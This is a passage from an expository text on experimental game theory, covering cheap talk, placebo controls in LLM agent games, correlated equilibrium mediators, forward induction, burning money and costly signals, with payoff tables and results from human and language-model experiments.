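The results for Harmony show why these gains are hard to interpret. The game has the following payoffs.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5, 5 | 3, 1 |
| **B** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Action A is better whatever the other player does (5 instead of 1, or 3 instead of 0), and both players do best when both choose it. Their interests don't conflict, and the game has only one equilibrium. A player with no idea what the partner will do should still choose A, so removing strategic uncertainty can't improve anything.

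Average payoffs in Harmony rose from 3.40 to 4.43 when the agents could exchange messages. Almost all of the increase came from two models, Qwen (from 2.37 to 4.68) and Granite (from 2.45 to 4.18). Gemma and Falcon, which already chose A most of the time, gained less than 0.1.

In the silent games, both agents in 591 of 600 Qwen pairs changed their action after every round. About three-quarters of these pairs alternated in step, so both agents earned 5 in one round and nothing in the next. They weren't choosing at random, because an agent that picks afresh each round with fixed odds switches at most half the time on average. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may tend to avoid repeating the letter they gave last. They did not test this by presenting the earlier rounds differently, and they always listed A before B. If they are right, the messages interrupted a mechanical habit, and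 the silent breakdown was a competence failure.

Messages raised the same models' average payoffs by 0.98 points in the stag hunt and by 1.04 in Harmony, where reassurance is worthless. The gain in the stag hunt is therefore no evidence that the agents had been unsure of each other, although someone who had run only that game would naturally have concluded that talk had reassured them. Any communication test on AI agents could include a game like Harmony as a control. It is cheap to run, and if talk improves play there, at least some of the effect has nothing to do with beliefs about the partner.

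The versions with and without messages also differed in other ways. Agents that could communicate received longer instructions, which described messages as tools for influencing others and included directions to evaluate them critically. These agents were also instructed not to disclose their choice of action, which is the kind of announcement that should, in theory, help in a stag hunt. And each of them had to write a sentence before acting, which may have steadied its play even if no one had received the sentence.

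### Two placebos that give different answers

To find out which feature of a message mattered, Lorè and colleagues took 38,400 decisions from games that agents had played with messages. They put each decision to the model again with the same history of play but different text just before the choice. In some cases this text was irrelevant, beginning "The sky is blue. Grass is green.", and was presented either as unrelated extra text or as a message from the partner. They also swapped the labels on the real messages, so that a model's own words were attributed to its partner, or the partner's words to the model.

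The outcome was the expected rate of switching. If a model chooses A with probability *p* in one round and *r* in the next, the chance that the two choices differ is *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*, which equals (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) + *r*(1 − *r*). The squared term measures how far the probability of choosing A moved between rounds, and the other two measure how random the choice is within each round. A model that chooses A with probability 0.9 both times has an 18% chance of switching, all of it from randomness within rounds. If the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the chance of switching is 82%, and 64 of those percentage points come from the change in probability.

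The table shows by how many percentage points each text reduced the expected rate of switching, compared with no text. Negative numbers mean the text made switching more likely.

| Text just before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Granite | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Agent's own message, labelled as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Partner's message, labelled as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −2.1 | −0.5 |
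| Agent's own message, labelled as its own | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Irrelevant text, not attributed to anyone | 7.4 | 4.8 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Irrelevant text, labelled as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −10.9 | −6.4 |
| No text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A few irrelevant remarks about the sky and the grass had more than half the effect of a real message on Qwen, and as much effect as a real message on Falcon. Both the irrelevant text and the partner's message made Qwen more decided within each round, but only the partner's message did much to hold its preference steady from one round to the next.

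The estimated effect of the message's content depends on the placebo. The partner's message reduced Qwen's switching by about 5.5 points compared with unattributed irrelevant text, and by 21 points compared with the same text labelled as the partner's. Granite did 3 points worse with the partner's message than with the unattributed text, but 10 points better than with the labelled text.

The labelled version keeps the sender and the format the same and changes only the words, but an irrelevant reply to a proposal isn't neutral. If Susan asked Roberto about dinner and he answered "The sky is blue", she would wonder whether he had understood her or was paying attention. The unattributed text avoids this problem but also removes the partner, so it can't control for contact. An experimenter needs both controls, and should be wary of any conclusion that holds against only one of them.

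When Qwen was shown its own message labelled as its partner's, the message steadied it as much as the partner's real message did. So the effect did not depend on learning what this particular partner had written. But both agents were copies of the same model with similar histories and probably wrote similar things, so an agent's own message may have been a fair guess at its partner's.

These replays are seriously limited as a placebo test because the model's new choices did not affect later rounds, and all the histories came from games with messages, in which play was already steadier. The effects are also much smaller than in live games. Real messages cut Granite's switching by 73.5 points on average in live games, but the latest message made almost no difference in the replays. Most of that effect must have built up over earlier rounds or come from something the replays held fixed. Only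 a live game in which agents exchange irrelevant sentences for ten rounds could show how much of the effect a placebo would produce.

In a second set of replays, Lorè and colleagues combined a standard message with the partner's last action. In the message, the sender said it intended to seek either a mutually beneficial outcome or its own highest score. After a partner had chosen A, the selfish message made Gemma about 12 points more likely to switch than the cooperative one did. After a partner had chosen B, it made Gemma 24 points less likely to switch. The same message can therefore have opposite effects depending on the partner's last action, which an average over all rounds would hide.

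Lorè and colleagues also found a pattern in the internal activity of two of the models that distinguished cooperative from selfish messages in the prisoner's dilemma, and removed it each time the model chose an action. At the most sensitive layer, Qwen's switching rose from 6% to 70%. That suggests the pattern helped keep the models' play steady. But the researchers did not remove a random pattern of the same kind for comparison, so the disruption may not be specific to what the messages said.

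### A ladder of channels

An experimenter can combine these controls by running the same game with four channels, each adding something to the one above it in the table.

| Channel | What it adds | What an improvement at this step suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | – |
| Placebo | contact, time to think, extra text | The players did not need information about the game. |
| Intention only | an announced action | They were unsure of each other or could not settle on one outcome. |
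| Free chat | explanations, promises in their own words, contingent plans, attitude | They lacked understanding, trust or a motive to cooperate, or needed a more complicated plan. |

The steps add up only if each channel contains the one before it. Moving from a chat about football to Charness's anonymous slips would add information about intentions but remove almost all the contact. The experimenter can avoid this by letting everyone chat about football first and then giving slips to only some of them, or by using a placebo slip in the same format, with a box to mark for tea or coffee instead of A or B.

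The experimenter also cannot assume that a feature has the same effect at every step. In the replays with Qwen, labelling a text as the partner's made it 8.6 points more steadying if it was the partner's real message but 15.6 points less steadying if it was irrelevant, so the experimenter cannot subtract a single effect of attribution. If the budget allows, it is safer to cross the features, so that relevant and irrelevant content each appear with and without a named sender.

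A step that brings no improvement is also ambiguous. When the number screen failed to raise contributions at Brown, the players may not have cared what the others intended, or they may have cared but not believed the numbers. The ladder can't separate these two explanations, because an announcement informs only players who trust it. If contributions rise once players can see what the others have actually contributed, the announcements failed because players didn't believe them.

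## What does a mediator or shared random signal reveal?

Suppose the two farmers have talked, but one still insists on Saturday and the other on Sunday. They can toss a coin to choose the day. If each expects the other to turn up on that day, each does best to turn up then too, even though the coin gives them no information about the ditch and binds neither of them.

A coin used in this way is a correlation device, a mediator or random signal that recommends actions to the players without changing the payoffs. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974. The device draws a combination of actions with probabilities that all players know, then recommends to each player their action in that combination. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying a recommendation when the others obey theirs.

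In a two-player game, let *p*(*a*, *o*) be the probability that the device recommends action *a* to one player and *o* to the other, and let *u*(*a*, *o*) be the first player's payoff. For every recommendation *a* and every alternative *b*, the sum of *p*(*a*, *o*)*u*(*a*, *o*) over all *o* must be at least the sum of *p*(*a*, *o*)*u*(*b*, *o*). Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, and so do some other patterns of play.

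### A public coin in battle of the sexes

Suppose a couple tosses a fair coin and goes to the fights after heads and to the ballet after tails. After heads, the partner who prefers the ballet gets 1 by going to the fights and nothing by going to the ballet alone. The other partner gets 2 by going to the fights and nothing by going to the ballet alone. These positions are reversed after tails, so each partner always does best to follow the coin if the other does too. They are then certain to meet, and each expects ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. Without the coin, each expects 0.67 in the mixed equilibrium, and less than 1 after any number of rounds of simultaneous talk.

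One-way talk can also make a meeting certain, but the speaker takes the better outcome. The same can happen in larger groups. Agranov describes an experiment by Feldhaus and Stauf in which a group of three needed one volunteer for a costly task, and one member could announce a plan. Most speakers said they would not volunteer, which prompted someone else to do so, and the speakers took all the gain. A fair coin gives everyone the same chance of the better outcome, although someone still ends up with less.

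### Private recommendations in chicken

A public coin isn't always the best device. Consider two drivers at the bridge with these payoffs, which differ from those in the earlier version of chicken:

| | Yield | Press on |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Press on** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the mixed equilibrium, each driver yields with probability 2/3. Yielding then has an expected payoff of 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 4.67, the same as pressing on (7 × 2/3). If a public coin flip decides who yields, each driver averages only (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5. The coin flip prevents collisions but also rules out the outcome with the highest joint payoff, in which both yield.

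A mediator can do better by keeping part of the draw secret. Suppose she draws one of three cards with equal probability. On the first card both drivers yield, on the second only one driver yields, and on the third only the other does. She tells each driver only whether to yield or press on.

- A driver whom she advises to press on knows that the other has been advised to yield. He gets 7 by obeying and 6 by yielding.
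- A driver whom she advises to yield thinks it equally likely that the other will yield or press on. He expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 by obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 by pressing on.

Both conditions hold, and each driver expects a payoff of (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. The secrecy is essential, because a driver who knew that both were about to yield would drive on.

The mediator can raise the probability of the card on which both drivers yield to at most one half. At that probability, a driver told to yield believes that the other will yield with probability 2/3, and he expects 4.67 whether he obeys or not. If the card were any more likely, he would press on. With its probability at one half, each driver's average payoff is 5.25, for a joint payoff of 10.5. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) reaches the same total in its own chicken example and uses a linear program to confirm that no correlated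 equilibrium does better.

### Why recommendations fail in the prisoner's dilemma

In Farrell and Rabin's joint enterprise, a player always earns 1 more from low effort than from high effort, whatever a recommendation reveals about the partner. A selfish player will therefore disobey every recommendation of high effort, and the only correlated equilibrium is low effort by both. If a recommendation raises cooperation in a one-shot dilemma, the players must care about something other than their own money, or be obeying without thinking about the payoffs. For example, a recommendation can reassure conditional cooperators that their partner will cooperate too.

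Some mediators can choose for the players instead of only recommending an action. *CoopEval* (2026) tests language-model agents in social dilemmas where players can delegate their choice to a mediator. Suppose the mediator chooses high effort for both partners if both delegate, and low effort for a partner who delegates alone. If one partner delegates, the other gets 7 by delegating too and at most 6 by refusing, so delegation by both is an equilibrium. This mediator changes the game because it lets each player's effort depend on whether the other delegates. If cooperation rises, the players lacked a way to commit, so their problem was more than equilibrium selection. *CoopEval* also had models design the mediators and checked whether cooperation was stable under their designs.

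### What a device adds to a communication test

A mediator or shared random signal that only recommends actions does not change the players' incentives. If a couple fail to meet both without communication and after two-way talk, but do meet when a coin toss determines the place, they already had a reason to coordinate but lacked a way to select one of the equilibria.

*Credible assignments in coordination games* (van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio, 1992) describes an early experiment in which players could not talk, but the experimenters publicly suggested an equilibrium that nobody had to follow. Crawford reports that when the game had three equally good equilibria that treated the players alike, players coordinated 40% of the time without a suggestion and 98% of the time with one. Two people choosing at random among three actions would match a third of the time, so the players had little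 to guide them without a suggestion. Suggestions of inefficient equilibria worked only 17–25% of the time, and suggestions of unequal ones 16%, so players were evidently not following suggestions just because the experimenters made them.

A suggestion can also reassure players who have no symmetry to break. *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game* extends this work to a game like the stag hunt. Most participants failed to reach the better equilibrium without a suggestion, but most always reached it when they were given one. So if a mediator or shared signal improves coordination, that doesn't show whether players needed help breaking symmetry or needed reassurance. Comparing one-way with two-way talk is a better way to tell.

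Players who can talk freely may also create a shared random signal of their own. In *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games*, Moreno and Wooders let three players talk before each chose heads or tails. Two of them won if all three choices matched, and the third won otherwise. If everyone chooses at random, the two allies win a quarter of the time. If they privately agree on a side that the third player can't guess, they win half the time. The allies' choices were highly correlated. So if players coordinate with a shared coin toss after failing with bare announcements, they may only have needed a richer channel, in which they could have agreed to toss a coin themselves.

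The signals also need a clear meaning. A device may recommend an action, such as "go to the fights", or it may show a red or green card and leave the players to work out what the colours mean. In theory this makes no difference if both devices implement the same equilibrium. *Coordination via correlation* (Duffy, Lai and Lim, 2016) explains this and then tests both kinds in battle of the sexes. But players who fail to coordinate with coloured cards may not have agreed on what the colours meant, so an experimenter who wants to test equilibrium selection should use signals that name the actions.

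### Which recommendations people follow

People might follow a recommendation because they understand the incentives, or just because they expect a good payoff from it. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, separated these possibilities with four sets of private recommendations in the game of chicken. Each player received 7 if both yielded and nothing if neither did. If only one yielded, that player received 3 and the other 9. The 192 participants in Pittsburgh played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, against changing opponents. They knew that they could ignore the recommendations, and they knew the probabilities used to generate them.

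In the table, the "Nash" recommendations always tell exactly one player to yield. The last column shows how often players would match the recommendations by chance if they ignored them and played the mixed equilibrium.

| Recommendations | One player yields | Both yield | Both press on | Average payoff if both obey | Followed | Followed by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 67% | 33% | 0% | 6.33 | 73% | 53% |
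| Nash | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6.00 | 67% | 50% |
| Bad | 80% | 0% | 20% | 4.80 | 54% | 48% |
| Very good | 20% | 80% | 0% | 6.80 | 60% | 58% |

The "very good" recommendations would give the highest payoff if followed, but they are not a correlated equilibrium. When a player is advised to yield, there is an 8/9 chance that the other player was too, so the player expects 8 from pressing on but only 6.56 from yielding. Participants learned to ignore these recommendations, following only 51% of them in the last five rounds. This is good evidence that they weren't just trying to please the experimenters.

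The "bad" recommendations are a correlated equilibrium, so each player does best to obey if the other does. But they sometimes lead to a collision, and when both players obey, each expects less than the 5.4 they would expect in the mixed equilibrium. Participants followed them only slightly more often than chance. Too few opponents obeyed for obeying to be reliably the better choice, so recommendations can fail even when they form a correlated equilibrium.

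Even the successful recommendations changed behaviour more than earnings. Participants averaged 5.44 points with good recommendations, 5.65 with Nash recommendations and 5.39 without any, and payoffs did not differ significantly among the four kinds. The statistical evidence on whether participants followed recommendations is also modest, because with only four sessions of each kind, the one-sided test that Duffy and Feltovich used can't give a p-value below 0.0625.

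### Distrust or dislike of the division

People may ignore a recommendation because they doubt that others will follow theirs. In *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, Cason and Sharma (2007) tested this using a version of chicken. Participants playing against other people followed about 80% of recommendations, but were reluctant to follow certain ones. When they played against robots that always obeyed, they followed recommendations often enough to reach the correlated equilibrium.

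Playing against robots also removes any concern about another person's earnings. Cason and Sharma therefore added a version in which other participants received the robots' earnings. People still obeyed, even though doing so could help someone else earn more than they did. Cason and Sharma conclude that disobedience came from uncertainty about what other people believed and would do, rather than from social preferences.

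Dislike of how payoffs are divided may matter more in other games. *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations* (Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal, 2018) compared six versions of battle of the sexes with 288 participants in Istanbul. The computer was equally likely to recommend either player's preferred outcome, and players who failed to coordinate got nothing. Anbarcı and colleagues illustrate the problem with a traffic light near a foul-smelling chemical plant. Both drivers have the same chance of a green light, but the one facing a red may be tempted to run it if the smell is bad enough.

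The table compares the rounds in which everyone received recommendations with rounds without them. The coordination rates are calculated from the frequencies of individual choices, assuming that paired players chose independently once they had their recommendations.

| Payoffs if they coordinate | Followed advice to take the larger payoff | Followed advice to take the smaller payoff | Coordination with recommendations | Coordination without |
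|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 7 | 92% | 84% | 79% | 48% |
| 13 and 7 | 87% | 79% | 71% | 47% |
| 10 and 4 | 94% | 67% | 65% | 43% |
| 7 and 1 | 91% | 58% | 57% | 36% |
| 10 and 1 | 87% | 47% | 48% | 32% |
| 13 and 1 | 92% | 41% | 42% | 30% |

Players nearly always accepted the larger payoff, but they accepted the smaller one less often as it shrank relative to the larger. Anbarcı and colleagues explain this by inequity aversion. Suppose a player who gets less than the other loses *α* in utility for each unit of the difference. Accepting the smaller payoff *n* when the other player gets *M* is then worth *n* − *α*(*M* − *n*), while failing to coordinate is worth 0. The player accepts if *α* is below *n*/(*M* − *n*), which is 7/3 for payoffs of 10 and 7 but only 1/12 for payoffs of 13 and 1.

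However, distrust would produce the same order. A selfish player who expects the other to obey with probability *s* gets *sn* on average by giving way and (1 − *s*)*M* by insisting. Giving way is better only if *s* is above *M*/(*M* + *n*), which is 59% for payoffs of 10 and 7 and 93% for 13 and 1. The thresholds for both explanations depend only on the ratio of *n* to *M*, so the ranking of the six games can't distinguish between them.

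In the two most unequal games, players told to take the smaller payoff even earned more on average by disobeying. With payoffs of 13 and 1, the other player obeyed 92% of the time, so disobeying earned about 1.08 and obeying 0.92. With payoffs of 10 and 1, disobeying earned 1.30 and obeying 0.87. Players who refused the smaller payoff in these games may have been indignant, but they may also have correctly judged that the risk was worth taking. An experimenter could separate these explanations by having people play the same games against partners who always obey, with another person receiving the partners' earnings, as Cason and Sharma did.

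Anbarcı and colleagues also mention two related findings. Kurz and colleagues found that making the device more likely to favour one player had little effect on obedience. Bone and colleagues found that people follow recommendations less often when a cooperative outcome has a higher joint payoff than the recommended one. So people may disobey because they have a better outcome in mind, even if it isn't an equilibrium.

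### Devices for language models

Copies of the same language model are an extreme case of players in identical positions. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) proves that identical agents who must act differently need some source of randomness to reach the best payoff, because without it they all do the same thing. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which proposes a reasoning method for agents that have to coordinate, shows how large the effect can be. On one competitive task, two agents using this method with identical role descriptions succeeded only 0.7% of the time at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most likely output.

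Publicly giving the agents different roles, such as "leader" and "follower", was enough to break the symmetry. This worked almost every time in larger teams, where the agents had only numbers to tell them apart. A public role works much like a coin tossed in advance, because the agents learn from it whose turn it is and what they can earn stays the same. Raising the temperature was not a substitute, because agents that randomise separately may still make clashing choices.

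This is strong evidence that the agents could not select an outcome, at least on that task. But the word "leader" may also suggest to a model how it ought to behave, so plain numbers are a better device. A model may also follow a recommendation only because it treats it as an instruction, as it might a partner's message. An experimenter can check this by recommending high effort in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, or by using something like Duffy and Feltovich's "very good" recommendations. If the model follows these just as readily, its obedience in battle of the sexes is weak evidence that it recognised an equilibrium.

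Language models also have trouble with signals that have no agreed meaning. In *Cat & Dog*, a game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), one agent can use a light to signal which animal it is, or accept a penalty to reveal the animal safely. Many agents chose the light and treated off and on as 0 and 1, although their partner might not use the same code. Most failures in the paper's more realistic tasks also came from mistaken assumptions about shared conventions.

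Agents' choices may be correlated even without a mediator or shared signal. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) uses the mixed equilibrium as a benchmark for agents without a shared signal. If they do better than that without communicating, something else must be coordinating them, which for copies of one model could be their common training. Adding a mediator or signal may then help little, even though the agents would have needed one with a less similar partner. Duffy and Feltovich ran a similar check on people. Without recommendations, the choices of the two groups of players were significantly correlated at the 5% level in only 4 of 64 blocks of rounds, about as many as chance would produce.

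Even a signal that recommends nothing can change what models do. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave agents a score for how similar they were to the other players. In the paper's version of chicken, most models started close to the mixed equilibrium, yielding 90% of the time. With almost any similarity score, they yielded more often, usually every time. No correlation device could make selfish players do this. The models may instead have reasoned that a similar partner would make the same choice. The scores worked less well in a three-player public goods game, where one model, Claude, stopped cooperating altogether. Telling agents that their partner is a copy of themselves may therefore change how they reason about the game, as well as give them a way to coordinate.

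A mediator must also be neutral for the test to work. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) models AI advisers that act strategically, each recommending actions to a large population of clients. The paper assumes that clients obey, so the adviser's interests partly determine who gets what. If two people coordinate on the advice of such an adviser, they may have lacked only a way to select an equilibrium, but the adviser may also have selected the one that suits it best.

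## What can costly signals show when free talk has failed?

Suppose one farmer promises to dig on Saturday, but his neighbour doesn't believe him because the farmer would say so whether or not he meant it. The farmer then pays to hire a pump for Saturday. If the hire costs more than he could gain by tricking his neighbour into digging alone, the neighbour now has a reason to believe him.

A cost makes a message credible when only a sender who means it would accept the cost. In Aumann's stag hunt, suppose the partner will hunt hares unless a message persuades him otherwise.

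- A hunter who will hunt stag if his partner believes him gets 9 instead of the 7 he would get from hares, so he gains 2 by being believed.
- A hunter who plans to hunt hares anyway gets 8 instead of 7, so he gains only 1.

A message that costs 1.5 is therefore worth sending only for a hunter who means to hunt stag. In Farrell and Rabin's joint enterprise, by contrast, a partner who means to shirk gains more by being believed (8 instead of 6) than one who means to work hard (7 instead of 6). Shirkers would accept any cost that honest partners would accept, so adding a cost to the message cannot make the promise credible if the players care only about their own payoffs.

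This difference makes costly signals useful for diagnosing why coordination failed. If players fail to coordinate with free messages but succeed when messages have a price, they probably lacked a reason to believe each other. But paying for messages also reduces their gain from coordinating. If both hunters pay 1.5, their joint payoff is 15, only 1 more than they would get from hunting hares.

### Giving up a sure payoff

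A player can also signal an intention without sending a message. Forward induction means inferring a player's intention from a costly choice they have already made. Elon Kohlberg proposed the idea in 1981 and illustrated it with a battle of the sexes in which one player can take a guaranteed payment, called an outside option, instead of playing.

Suppose the partner who prefers the fights can either take a sure 1.5 or enter the game, where meeting at the fights is worth 2 to that partner and meeting at the other event is worth 1. The other partner sees this choice before they both decide where to go.

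1. If she enters and goes to the ballet, she gets at most 1. She would have done better to take the 1.5.
2. If she enters, she must therefore be planning to go to the fights, where she can get 2.
3. Her partner works this out and goes to the fights too, because he gets 1 there and nothing at the ballet.
4. She expects this, so she enters and gets 2.

This argument works only if the option is worth between 1 and 2. If it were worth only 0.5, she could sensibly enter with either meeting in mind, so her partner would learn little from her entry. If it were worth more than 2, she would never enter.

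She also has to trust her partner to follow the argument. If she enters and goes to the fights, she expects 2*s*, where *s* is the chance that he goes there too. Entering is therefore better than the sure 1.5 only if *s* is above 75%. Even a player who understands forward induction should take the 1.5 if she is only 70% sure that her partner will follow it.

### An option that works without being used

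In 1992, Elchanan Ben-Porath and Eddie Dekel published a more surprising version, in which a player can destroy some of her own payoff before the game, which economists call burning money. Suppose the same partner can publicly burn 0.5 before both choose where to go.

1. If she burns 0.5 and goes to the ballet, she gets at most 0.5. Without burning anything, she could guarantee herself an average of 2/3 by going to the fights a third of the time and to the ballet otherwise. So she would never burn money and then go to the ballet.
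2. If she burns money, her partner should therefore expect her at the fights and go there. This gives her 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.
3. She can now count on 1.5 by burning, just as she could with the outside option. If she doesn't burn anything, she must be hoping for more than 1.5, and only the fights can give her that.
4. Her partner should therefore go to the fights even when she burns nothing. She keeps her 0.5 and gets the full 2.

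The option to burn money selects her favourite equilibrium although she never uses it, so signalling costs the couple nothing. But her partner has to think about why she didn't burn money when she never needed to. The argument also depends on only one player having the option. Blume, Kriss and Weber (2016), in *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages*, explain that this kind of step-by-step elimination no longer predicts the outcome when both players can burn money.

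### Outside options in the laboratory

In their 1993 test of forward induction, Cooper and colleagues used a battle of the sexes with payoffs of 600 and 200. Without an outside option, pairs reached one of the two pure-strategy equilibria less than 42% of the time. If a player turns down an option worth between 200 and 600, play should move to the equilibrium that player prefers. An option worth less than 150 should make no difference, because a player can expect 150 even from the mixed equilibrium.

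Cooper and colleagues found only limited support for forward induction, and the option also worked by drawing attention to one of the equilibria. Citing an earlier version of this work, Blume and colleagues say that even an irrelevant option might create such a focal point, an outcome that stands out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. An experimenter who tested only a relevant option could wrongly attribute this effect to an inference from the player's sacrifice.

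Blume and colleagues report that other experiments have also given mixed results. In a stag hunt experiment, pairs mostly hunted stag together after the player with an outside option turned it down, if the option was relevant. In a later battle of the sexes experiment, players benefited from having an option but often took it when forward induction implied they should not. Brandts and Holt found support for forward induction only in simple games where players just had to rule out dominated strategies, as in the example above.

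Evdokimov and Rustichini (2016), in *Forward induction*, asked players in a battle of the sexes with an outside option to explain their reasoning. Many understood forward induction very well, and those who did were more likely to behave as it predicts than those who reasoned that moving first gives an advantage. But players who had the option often lacked confidence that their partners would understand the signal. They may have taken the sure payment because, as above, they were less than 75% sure of their partner.

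Moving first can also help a player who sacrifices nothing. Brandts, Cabrales and Charness (2007) studied a market in which a firm could pay to commit itself before a rival made its decision. The first firm tended to keep the market, contrary to the forward-induction argument. Participants seemed to think that moving first gave a firm an advantage even if it had not paid, and experience did not change this.

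### Burning money or just going first?

Huck and Müller (2005), in *Burning money and (pseudo) first-mover advantages*, tested burning money in a battle of the sexes. Players burned money in only about 6% of cases, close to the theoretical prediction that they never need to. The player who could burn money tended to get their preferred outcome, as Ben-Porath and Dekel predicted, when the experimenters presented the game as a sequence of moves, but had no advantage when the same game was presented as a single payoff table.

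Huck and Müller also ran a control in which the first player chose between two identical games. This choice cost nothing and could not reveal any intention, but it favoured the first player in much the same way as the option to burn money. So players seem to have responded mainly to the order of moves.

Sacrifices may still carry information. Ninety-six students in Wrocław played a similar game after practice rounds, with pictures instead of payoff tables. In one version, the first player decided whether to destroy a unit of their own payoff. In the other, the first player pressed one of two keys without knowing which one would destroy it. The order of moves was the same in both versions, but a loss could signal an intention only in the first, where it was deliberate.

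Players who could choose to burn money did so in 37.5% of rounds. After burning money, they were more likely to go for the larger payoff, and their partners were more likely to let them have it. Accidental losses had significantly less effect on either player. There was less evidence that players benefited from having the option but not using it, as one would expect if people find the first steps of the argument easier than the last.

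### Messages with a small price

Blume and colleagues gave both players the same option to avoid favouring one. Their 250 participants in Pittsburgh played 40 rounds of the stag hunt from Cooper and colleagues' 1992 experiment, in which each player earns 1000 points if both hunt stag, while hunting hare guarantees 800. Partners changed at random after each round. In most sessions, players could announce either action before choosing, or stay silent. An announcement cost 0, 10, 100 or 300 points, depending on the session. At 2,500 points to the dollar, the cheapest paid message cost less than half a cent.

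When a message costs 10 or 100, forward induction makes an unusual prediction. Of the outcomes in which players don't randomise, it allows only the one where both hunters stay silent and hunt stag. Suppose instead that they expect to stay silent and hunt hares. If one of them unexpectedly pays 10 for a message, he cannot be planning to hunt hares, since that would leave him with 790 instead of 800. He must be hoping for 990 from a joint stag hunt, so his partner should hunt stag too, which makes the message worth buying. Hunters who expect to stay silent and hunt stag already get 1000 each and would only lose by paying for a message.

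If a message cost 300, the sender would end up with only 700 even if both players then hunted stag. No rational player would send one, so a player would learn nothing from a partner's silence.

| Price of a message | Players who announced "stag" | Players who hunted stag | Players who hunted stag when neither had sent a message | Average joint payoff after message costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages possible | – | 42% | 42% | 1,530 |
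| 0 | 89% | 87% | (only 12 choices) | 1,860 |
| 10 | 24% | 83% | 75% | 1,720 |
| 100 | 11% | 76% | 72% | 1,740 |
| 300 | 5% | 28% | 23% | 1,400 |

The joint payoffs are approximate figures worked out from the choices and earnings that Blume and colleagues report.

Even a tiny price stopped most people from sending messages, but most of them still hunted stag. They seem to have taken a partner's silence as a sign that the partner saw no need to pay. If they had taken it as unwillingness to commit, they would have turned to hares. They did not have to learn this. In the first round, when neither player had sent a message, participants were about 23 percentage points more likely to hunt stag if a message would have cost 10 or 100 than if messages were impossible (p = 0.025).

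The price of 300 is the irrelevant control. At this price, players had the same buttons and announcements but mostly hunted hares, so having a channel did not by itself lead them to hunt stag. Both players also had the same option, so neither stood out or moved first.

The baseline without messages is less secure, because it consists of three sessions of ten people, and in one of them players hunted stag 85% of the time. When messages cost 10, hunting stag after mutual silence was only just worthwhile, earning 809 points on average against a guaranteed 800 from hunting hare.

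### What recovery and continued failure can mean

If coordination improves after a player turns down an outside option or burns money, there are several possible explanations. One that Blume and colleagues mention is loss avoidance, and Cachon and Camerer's results suggest that it may explain some of the apparent successes of forward induction. People who have paid to play may avoid actions that cannot earn back the fee, and expect others to do the same. Loss avoidance would improve coordination even if the fee were compulsory, although players could infer nothing about each other's intentions from a compulsory fee.

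Experimenters can use two controls to distinguish these explanations. The table shows when each explanation predicts an improvement.

| Why coordination improves | A player chooses to give up a relevant amount | A player turns down an irrelevant option | Chance or the rules impose the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choice reveals an intention | yes | no | no |
| One player stands out | yes | yes | yes, if only that player pays |
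| One player moves first | yes | yes | yes, if the order stays the same |
| Players avoid losses | yes | no | yes |

If only the deliberate sacrifice helps, the players probably needed evidence of each other's intentions, but that doesn't show why free talk failed. In the Pittsburgh game, free messages also worked well, because a hare hunter had no reason to lie. A stricter test would use a game in which free promises fail, such as the Manchester stag hunt where a hare hunter gets 700 or 900 and agreements to hunt stag mostly broke down. If the partner believes the sender, an honest promise in that game is worth 300 to the sender and a false one is worth 200. A message that costs 250 should then be credible, even though a free one was not.

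If coordination still fails, the experimenter should first check whether anyone used the signal. Players who never send a costly message may have found it too expensive or doubted that others would understand it. If they sent it and their partners ignored it, the price may have been low enough for a dishonest sender to pay too, or the partners may not have followed the reasoning. To check for misunderstanding, the experimenter can present the game as a sequence of moves instead of a table, as Huck and Müller did.

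We would expect persistent failure in a prisoner's dilemma with selfish players, but it can also happen when a joint outcome would suit everyone. In battle of the sexes, both partners may burn money to insist on their favourite places and still end up in different places, because their signals don't break the symmetry between them.

### When the signal costs more than it gains

Even a signal that works can leave the players worse off. In the Manchester game, two hunters who both pay 250 and hunt stag receive a joint payoff of 1,500, compared with 1,400 from hunting hares. If one pair in ten paid for the messages but one partner then hunted hares, that pair would receive only 400, and the average across all pairs would fall to 1,390.

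In Pittsburgh, players who had to pay for messages spent very little on them, averaging about 5 points per pair at a price of 10 and about 24 at a price of 100. But their joint payoffs were more than 100 points lower than those of players with free messages, mainly because more of them hunted stag alone. Part of this gap may be chance, since Blume and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how often players hunted stag at prices of 0, 10 and 100.

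The cost matters more when a player is trying to convey a fact. In the Crawford–Sobel model, burning money can make full honesty an equilibrium whatever the sender's bias *b*. Suppose a sender who reports the state *t* has to burn 2*bt*. Exaggerating by a small amount *e* gains her 2*be* − *e*² by moving the action closer to what she wants, but she has to burn an extra 2*be*. So she does best to tell the truth, even at a bias of 1/4, where free messages convey nothing.

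Both players then gain 0.083 on average, because the action matches the state exactly. But the sender burns an average of *b*, or 0.25, so the joint payoff falls by 0.083. At biases of 1/8, 1/20 and 1/100, burning enough to reveal the state fully also gives the two players a lower joint payoff than the most informative free messages would. An experimenter who measured only how accurately the receiver matched the state would record a complete success in all four cases.

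## When does adding a channel lower joint payoffs?

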